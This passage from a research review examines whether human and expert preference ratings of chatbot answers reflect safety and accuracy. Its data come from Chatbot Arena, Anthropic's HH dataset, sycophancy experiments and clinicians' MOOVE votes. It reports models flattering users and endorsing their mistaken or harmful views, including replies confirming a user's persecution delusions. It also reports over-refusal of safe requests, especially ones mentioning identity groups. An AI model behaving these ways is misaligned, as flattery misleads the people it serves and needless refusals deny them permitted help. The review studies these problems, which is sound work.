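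Answers lost 14 points when they avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions. This effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals cannot fully explain it. Because sexual content is not always a safety failure, this result is better evidence of what visitors wanted than of their tolerance for harm.

Arena visitors write their own requests, so someone who asks for something toxic presumably recognises it in the answer, and their vote probably reflects how little weight they give to harm. By contrast, someone who votes for answer A in the chilli recipe example would care a great deal about being poisoned but doesn't know that the beans are dangerous. Studies of refusals and offensive language provide little evidence about such hidden harm, and clinicians' ratings are a better source.

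Training on Arena votes can also make a reward model prefer unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues trained one on these votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of several answers and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions. The researchers then reversed the votes in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills such as maths and following instructions.

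The same kind of correction moved 16 of 30 models in the arena's ranking by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 66%, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Shifts this large are possible because contested requests are far more common in the arena data than the rarity calculation assumes. Explicit refusals appeared in 8.8% of the pairs. The corrected ranking reflects the researchers' judgement of which answers should have won, so it is no longer a record of what visitors preferred.

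### Most people call safety a tie

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which people judged safety separately from overall quality. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, ran the study on 28 models with 23,404 participants in the US and the UK. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice and for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or a tie on five questions, including one about the overall winner and one about "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

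Raters called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner and 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. So the safety ranking is based on about two-fifths as many decided votes as the overall ranking.

Many of these ties may be correct. If someone asks two models to help plan a holiday, both will probably give safe answers. In the arena data, Gemini's ratings showed no difference in harm in 94% of pairs. It is therefore more surprising that HUMAINE's raters picked a winner on safety in 35% of their judgements.

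Part of the reason is the question's wording, which covered "reliability, transparency, ethical conduct, and safety". A participant could pick a winner because one model seemed more reliable, even if neither had said anything dangerous. Some participants may also have repeated their overall verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five questions, which could mean that overall impressions influenced answers to the safety question or that it was the best model on each.

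A tie also doesn't show how safe the answers were. Participants could reasonably call a tie between two harmless answers, two equally dangerous ones, or two whose dangers they couldn't judge, and an evaluator who sees only the 65% cannot tell these cases apart.

### Choosing the less harmful of two bad answers

In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, published in 2022, raters judged harm separately from helpfulness. In the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two replies, taking factual accuracy into account. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then marked the *more harmful* reply. The dataset records the other reply as the preferred one. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to get more varied conversations.

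With these instructions, raters do tend to vote against harmful replies. Movva and colleagues analysed the dataset and found that engaging with a violent or illegal request, instead of refusing it, lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 percentage points.

But the preferred reply was often harmful as well. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred in the harmless part, a random tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

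| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: made no sense, repeated the question or misunderstood it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: did what was asked, or expressed harmful views about minorities | 43.7% |

Fewer than one in eight of the "harmless" replies were good answers to a harmful request. The crowdworkers had not necessarily made mistakes. If both replies explain how to steal, a rater can only pick the worse one, and a nonsensical reply is less harmful than working instructions for theft. The researchers sorted the replies themselves and read each conversation only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the acceptable share would have to be several times larger for most of the "harmless" replies to be good answers.

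Without a definition of harm, some crowdworkers tried to provoke the model with questions about violent crime, while others asked what it would write in alphabet soup. The dataset gives both kinds of conversation equal weight.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older language models that had no extensive safety training on the dataset. Models trained on the helpful part alone refused fewer than 2% of unsafe requests, while those trained on both parts refused between 44% and 63%. But training on both parts also raised refusals of *safe* requests from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%.

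Some of this apparent safety came from responses that only expressed confusion. The test counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the models had learned to produce lines like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The models also refused more often when a request mentioned certain groups of people. The model based on GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests containing the term "African American" but only 30% of those containing "young". The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset than in the helpful part. Removing conversations that mentioned any of 50 such identity terms reduced unnecessary refusals in two of the three models.

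*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a more favourable result from the same dataset. The researchers scored a sample of preferred and rejected replies with Detoxify, a program that detects toxic language. Most replies in both groups scored close to zero, but very toxic ones were more common among the rejected. Adding toxicity scores to a reward model's inputs improved its predictions of the raters' choices from 0.74 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Toxicity scores improved the predictions more than length, refusals or similarity to the prompt did.

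This is evidence that raters respond to harm, but Oprea and Bâra don't report the size of the difference in toxicity. They also pooled the helpful part of the dataset with the harmless part, where crowdworkers were explicitly told to mark the more harmful reply. They found refusals in 72–73% of both preferred and rejected replies and concluded that refusals hardly matter. But about three-quarters of the dataset consists of ordinary requests for help, so their detector probably counted many replies that were not refusals.

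Toxic language is also a poor measure of harm. In one of their examples, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The rejected reply suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. The preferred reply is more polite, but it recommends theft: finding someone gullible and tricking them into handing over their wallet or phone.

### What the instructions change

The arena and the Helpful and Harmless dataset suggest that raters' instructions can reverse their preference between refusal and compliance. Arena visitors, who simply chose the better answer, favored compliance. The dataset's crowdworkers favored refusals when they had to identify the more harmful reply.

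The comparison is only suggestive, because the people, models and requests also differed. A better experiment would show the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups and ask one group which answer is better and the other which is less harmful. HUMAINE comes closest, since each participant answered both an overall question and a safety question about the same conversation, but participants chose their own topics and so may have had few safety problems to judge.

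Instructions mostly affect how much weight raters give to harm they have noticed. Asking "which recipe is more harmful?" would be little help to a rater who has never heard of the toxin in kidney beans, though it might prompt them to look up whether the ingredients are safe.

### Do raters have a stable view of harm?

All of this assumes that raters already have an opinion about harm when they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that raters often may not. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions to describe three ways a rating can fail to reflect a real preference.

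People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called **non-attitudes**. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In PRISM, one participant gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

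**Constructed preferences.** People sometimes form a judgement on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Another PRISM participant gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

Raters may interpret the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating the question will not reveal the disagreement. The crowdworkers who tested a model with prompts about violent crime and those who used prompts about alphabet soup seem to have interpreted "harmful" differently too.

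Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by looking for cases where one person had rated two very similar items. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of *prompts* from 0 to 100, the scores differed by at least that much in 36% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

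Rater inconsistency affected the overall harm judgments in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that harm labels can depend heavily on whose ratings count. It leaves open whether the inconsistent raters had a preference, and there are several reasons to think they may have had one.

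A rater can firmly believe that sabotaging a reactor is terrible and still fail to see that "maximise power output" describes sabotage. Like the voter who likes the chilli recipe, this rater has a stable preference but has missed the danger. Clearer wording or technical knowledge would fix this, but discarding the rater would lose a real opinion.

Context can also change a score without changing the underlying preference. PRISM participants often scored several models' answers side by side, so the same greeting might reasonably get 100 next to a rude reply and 50 next to a warmer one. A person who is unsure what score the greeting deserves would probably still consistently prefer it to an insult.

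A preference can be real without being perfectly stable. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a measurable preference for A, equal to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, and say that ratings range from no signal to a strong one. They would identify real preferences by whether a person's answers stay similar over time and across wordings, fit the person's related views and predict what the person does.

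Their evidence for non-attitudes is also narrower than it appears. They examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the 57% does not estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Still, the problem is not confined to a few careless people. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, compared with 20% of pairs overall, which suggests that a minority of participants with many consistent pairs pulled the overall rate down.

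The link between consistency and higher harm scores may also have a simple statistical explanation. A rater who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whether or not they read carefully. Removing inconsistent raters could then favour strict raters over accurate ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare the ratings with specialists' prior assessments of how dangerous the prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, which they describe as an open question.

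## Do people rate answers higher when the answers agree with them?

People tend to rate an answer higher when it takes their side. This is clear in experiments on personal conflicts, even when most outsiders would blame the person asking. The preference is weaker in large collections of ordinary votes, and it is partly justified there because users are often right.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users when they need correction or criticism. Suppose a cook making chilli tells a chatbot, "My grandmother never boiled kidney beans and nobody got ill, so I'm skipping that step." It would be sycophantic to reply, "Trust your grandmother, she clearly knew what she was doing." A better reply would say that the family was lucky and the beans need a hard boil. But if the cook had said that the beans need boiling, "You're right" would have been a good answer. Researchers measuring sycophancy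 therefore need to know whether the user was right as well as whether the model agreed.

The idea that ratings reward sycophancy comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and others. They found that five AI assistants sometimes dropped correct answers when users challenged them, and gave kinder feedback on a text when users said they had written it. They also found that answers matching a user's views could win in human preference data without being more truthful. This suggested that the assistants behaved this way because people prefer answers that agree with them and developers train models on those preferences. Researchers have since tested in several ways whether people prefer such answers.

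### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advice-givers. They took 3,027 requests for personal advice that a Reddit user or a professional columnist had already answered. A language model then labelled whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

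Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same research, gives the underlying rates for the advice requests. Humans endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%, more than twice the human rate. If the 49% were a relative increase, the models' average would be only 58%, lower than the rate of any single model.

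These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority for both humans and models. When the researchers counted every reply, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users' actions more often than humans did.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. When one poster left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree after finding no bins in a park, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

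### What participants gave higher ratings

The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how people rate such replies. In two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in a Reddit dispute where the community had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people chatted with a model about a conflict from their own lives.

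Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by up to 62% in the imagined disputes. They were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends.

Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable chat model with a harsh alternative. According to the preprint's prompts, one model had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. No participant talked to a model that weighed both sides. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as unspoken approval.

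For the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. A model that flatly condemns someone for this may be wrong, so a low rating could be fair. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people favour unwarranted agreement, because other people had already judged the poster to be at fault. Sycophantic replies had at least as large an advantage in these disputes as in the live chats.

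Many participants probably didn't notice the sycophancy, so they had no reason to mark it down. Some described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found comments like these in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic replies and 8% of those on the critical ones.

### Flattery against a neutral alternative

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added the missing neutral option. They had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, in random order. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. Participants then picked the version they most wanted to keep talking to.

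The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two versions got about 25% and 20%. If people who chose the least popular version had instead split between the remaining two in the same proportions as everyone else, the sycophantic version would have beaten the runner-up with about 69% of the vote, a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.8.

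People who chose the agreeable version tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

In another experiment, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral version and rated four kinds of support separately. They rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support, for recognising their strengths and for giving them certainty. The two versions did not differ significantly on practical advice and new perspectives, the item closest to informativeness. An evaluator who asked only about information would therefore have found little difference between the versions, even though the overall choice favoured the sycophantic one.

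Some harms also appear too late to affect a rating given at the end of a conversation. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants in the AI groups to have 12 conversations each on topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Participants who talked to the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than those who talked to the neutral one did, but they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

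### Does more sycophancy earn higher ratings?

If people simply liked agreement, they should rate the most agreeable model highest. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no instructions about how to treat users. An "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful and change its mind only for good reasons. A "soft" sycophantic version was supportive and criticised gently, while a "hard" one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

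The researchers first measured how the versions behaved. One test used TruthfulQA questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing a different answer. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one version each. The last two columns show how much higher each version scored than the objective one on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment:

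| Version | Validated the user | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 78% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | 94% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophantic | 94% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without pressure, but the objective version was much better at sticking to a correct answer. Even so, participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and trusted it less than the baseline.

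This does not show that people preferred false answers, because the accuracy scores came from factual questions and the ratings from policy discussions, where reasonable people disagree. No participant rated the model after it refused to give up a correct fact. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

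Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the baseline. One likely reason is that the baseline was already agreeable. On two-choice survey questions, it took the user's stated side 71.7% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time. Its average satisfaction score was 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point.

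Developers may therefore gain little approval by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but they are still discouraged from fixing sycophancy because making it more candid may lose them some. However, candour did not visibly harm people's work in a second study, in which 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

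### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary chatbot use rather than experiments, where participants know that researchers are watching and chats are usually short. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Language models read the conversations so the researchers could count patterns without seeing users' messages.

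One pattern was "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. The researchers measured the potential because a transcript rarely shows what someone believed afterwards. The model might fail to correct a wrong statistic in a mild case, or confirm a user's delusion about a government plot or supply made-up information in a severe one. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, the rate used in the earlier calculation about win rates.

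The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In some conversations, users said ordinary events, such as technical glitches, proved that people were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs up more often than the average conversation.

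These are correlations among people who chose to leave a rating. Someone in a crisis might give a thumbs up out of gratitude for hours of sympathetic attention, whatever the model said about the facts. The researchers also mention that people may sincerely want to defer to an AI.

In about 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users still held the belief at the end of the conversation, so they had no reason to complain. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and came back to express regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given before they sent the message would not have reflected that regret.

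The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the answer with more potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions higher than the alternative. This is weaker evidence about people than the thumbs data.

### Ordinary votes show a smaller preference

The strongest evidence against a general preference for flattery comes from researchers at Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined votes from three datasets: Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and Community Alignment, which collected the choices of people in five countries to study differences in values.

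They kept the conversations in which a user had made some claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and scored each answer's agreeability from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, explicit validation. On a test set of 299 examples, its verdicts on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92% of the time. The researchers then calculated a margin for each dataset:

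$$\text{margin} = P(\text{preferred answer more agreeable}) - P(\text{preferred answer less agreeable})$$

The last row of this table is calculated from the rows above it:

| | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
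| Margin, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| More agreeable answer's share of votes when the two differed | 59% | 59% | 52% |

The margins are small partly because many pairs of answers were equally agreeable. When one answer was more agreeable, people in the first two datasets chose it 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, people showed almost no preference for the more agreeable answer.

The margin works the same way as the "strength" that Findeis and colleagues calculated for other traits in Chatbot Arena. Agreeability has a strength of about 0.09, roughly half the 0.16 they found for length. The comparison is approximate because the Meta researchers looked only at conversations where the user had made a claim. Their margins also don't separate agreement from qualities that often come with it, such as a warmer tone.

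A preference for agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also calculated margins for different kinds of claims:

| User's claim | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about a fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

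The first row reflects well on preference ratings, since people should prefer an answer that confirms a true claim to one that disputes it. The researchers conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin among the combinations they list is for invalid moral claims.

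That 23.4-point margin implies that about 74% of voters who saw a difference in agreeability chose the more agreeable answer, assuming answers to invalid moral claims differed in agreeability as often as arena answers did overall. The arena margin also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in the Helpful and Harmless dataset it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

### Why the results differ

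The experiments and the vote counts are compatible because they measured different things. The experimenters created large differences in agreement by instructing one model to take the user's side and another to stay neutral or object. In everyday comparisons, two chatbots often agree with the user to the same degree, so the user can't choose between them on that basis. Someone who strongly prefers flattery when the difference is clear can therefore contribute little to the average margin in the vote counts.

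The experiments also concentrated on personal matters. People asking about a quarrel with a friend have more to lose from criticism than someone who has mixed up two dates and may be happy to learn the right one. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use, where about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A strong preference for validation in personal advice would not show up in a dataset full of coding and homework questions.

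Differences in who voted may explain much of the contrast over invalid moral claims. Arena visitors bring their own opinions to the site, while the crowdworkers behind the Helpful and Harmless dataset chose answers on behalf of a simulated user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's participants may have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind. Earlier studies found that Arena voters tend to dislike refusals, and they may also dislike answers that lecture them. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same answers to the people who made the claims and to strangers.

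People also differ in how they react to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and the comments below them. Many users complained about replies that opened with praise when they just wanted an answer. One user building a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others, including people coping with trauma or isolation, looked for affirmation and valued it.

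Sycophantic models can get both complaints and high ratings, probably because people don't always notice flattery. Reddit users who complain about it have noticed it, but the participants who called a sycophantic model objective had not. Crude flattery annoys people who recognise it, while an answer that calmly gives reasons why the user is right can pass for good advice.

### Causes other than human votes

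Sycophancy can arise without human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this with LLM judges, language models that score answers in place of people. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric still rewarded models that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

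The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, each using a judge that followed a rubric rewarding one value. For each value, they also trained a copy with a rubric that rewarded the opposite. On average, copies trained to follow a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite. The rate was higher for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

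Information about the user can also make a trained model more sycophantic. In a test of 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before a question written for that person raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, while a profile of a different person made little difference. Raters who compare answers written without a profile can't detect this increase.

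Sycophancy has also outlasted other well-known faults. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", November 2026), the Russian journalist Губайловский describes a study by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague. They took 50 widely cited model behaviours from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had almost disappeared, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three faults, including the tendency to agree with users, had grown stronger.

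One plausible reason is that invented references are easier to catch than sycophancy. A program can look up whether a paper exists, but detecting sycophancy requires judging whether the user was right. User approval may add to the problem, though a trend across models can't establish its cause. Sycophancy also varies widely between models. Without any user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of their answers.

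## Do experts' preferences track accuracy and safety better?

Experts seem to pay more attention to errors than other raters do. When they see a difference in safety, they usually vote for the safer answer. But they often disagree about which answer is better, and a ranking built from their votes can place a model that fails often above one that fails rarely.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. The largest study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The votes come from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write medical questions, often short patient cases with a trap in them, and then compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

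Clinicians on MOOVE also score answers from −2 to +2 on separate criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (which includes agreement with current guidelines). A score of −1 means the answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. The researchers count both scores as failures.

The workshop paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* concluded from 18,685 votes that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. A later paper by the same researchers reached the same conclusion.

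Their main example is the most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But clinicians barely preferred GPT-OSS to Gemini. The models' Bradley-Terry scores were 0.82 and 0.73, which predicts that GPT-OSS would win only 52% of votes between the two, and the 95% intervals around the scores overlap. So the example shows that clinicians were almost indifferent between two models with very different failure rates, not that they favoured the more harmful one. A hospital that picks the top-ranked model would still get the one that failed more often on harmlessness.

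Comparing GPT-OSS with Llama 3.3 70B supports the researchers' conclusion better. Llama failed on harmlessness in 6.8% of ratings, but its Bradley-Terry score was only −0.53, which predicts that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over it 79% of the time.

### Votes rarely contradict the voter's own scores

For 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, Elhassan and colleagues had complete data on both answers. They subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score on each criterion. Their published figures imply the following:

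| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower | Share choosing the better answer when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |

The researchers instead emphasise that in 46.0% of votes, the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness than the rejected one, and they call these votes uninformative about safety. But ties account for 42 of those 46 percentage points. A tie between two perfectly safe answers isn't a problem, since the clinician has to choose on other grounds. A tie between two dangerous answers is more worrying, because the vote doesn't show that the chosen answer was dangerous. The published rates don't separate the two kinds of tie.

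Clinicians voted for the answer they had scored as less safe only 4.0% of the time. When the two answers' safety scores differed, they chose the safer one in about 93% of cases. In the datasets that Findeis and colleagues analysed, the less harmful answer won between a third and two-thirds of such votes. A language model judged harm in those datasets, and matching its judgements is a harder test than matching one's own scores.

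### One person made both judgements

The 93% probably overstates how well a clinician's vote tracks safety, because the same clinician gave both the vote and the scores. A clinician who has already chosen an answer may score it generously on everything. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this in crowdworkers, who reported more factual errors in answers whose only flaw was irrelevance.

A clinician who doesn't know about a danger will miss it both when voting for a response and when rating its harmlessness. A doctor who has never heard of the toxin in kidney beans might vote for the unsafe slow-cooker recipe and give it +2 for harmlessness, and the analysis would count that vote as a success.

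A fairer test would compare one clinician's vote with another clinician's scores. Clinicians disagree enough that the result would probably be well below 93%. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports on 1,325 MOOVE pairs that at least two clinicians had reviewed. The reviewers were unanimous on only 576 (43%). A clinician's verdict (first answer, second answer or equal) matched the most common verdict among the pair's other reviewers 58.0% of the time.

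Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} \approx \frac{0.58 - 0.39}{1 - 0.39} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between individual clinicians judging the same pair of answers was only 0.22. Even on pairs where everyone had preferred the same answer, kappa for which answer was *safer* was 0.31. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is very common, as ties are on safety, so the 0.31 may overstate the disagreement.

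To see how much this could matter, suppose that a second clinician agrees with the first about which answer is safer 75% of the time. If the first clinician's vote matches their own safety scores 93% of the time, it will match the second clinician's view in about

$$0.93 \times 0.75 + 0.07 \times 0.25 \approx 0.72$$

of cases. The 75% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the vote and the second clinician's view have no other connection.

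Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong, because advice that is safe in a hospital with a laboratory may be dangerous in a rural clinic. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked four clinicians to review instructions for writing medical questions, the panel objected to a blanket ban on "outdated" treatments, because such treatments can be appropriate where resources are scarce.

Agreement on safety also seems to vary by field. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), pairs of clinicians agreed more often on which answer was safer than on which was better overall.

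### Does presentation count for more than safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict clinicians' votes from different kinds of information. They used the accuracy and harmlessness scores in one model, and what they call surface features in another: length, clarity and completeness. A third model used only refusals and advice to escalate the case. They measured each model's success with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

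$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell_{\text{model}}}{\ell_{\text{coin}}}$$

To get ℓ, take the probability that a model gave to each vote that clinicians actually cast, and add up the logarithms. The "coin" gives every vote 50%. A pseudo-R² of 0 is no better than tossing that coin, and 1 means predicting every vote with certainty. The last column below converts the results into the probability that each model typically gave to the actual vote, using a geometric average:

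| Information used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusals and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Everything | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. The difference is two percentage points in the last column, and the two overlap heavily. If they were independent, their pseudo-R² values should add up to roughly 0.551 + 0.588 = 1.139, which is above the maximum of 1, but using both gives only 0.731. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by 0.18. The remaining 0.41, more than half of the total, could be attributed to either. An accurate answer is often also clear and complete,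 and these models don't show which quality won the vote.

"Surface" is also a questionable name for two of the three features, clarity and completeness. The same clinicians who voted also scored these features, and completeness matters for safety. An answer about chest pain that doesn't mention when to call an ambulance is incomplete and could be deadly. Only length is clearly superficial, and the comparison doesn't show how much length contributes by itself.

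The figure for refusals and escalation is tiny, whereas on Chatbot Arena, refusing a request reduced an answer's votes more than any other feature did. Clinicians may still care about refusals, because few answers on MOOVE contained one, and even a strong reaction to a rare feature can explain only a few votes.

### Preferred models and failing models

Even if individual votes favour safer answers, the resulting ranking might not favour safer models. Elhassan and colleagues plotted models' harmlessness failure rates against their places in the preference ranking and reported a correlation of −0.61 on the figure.

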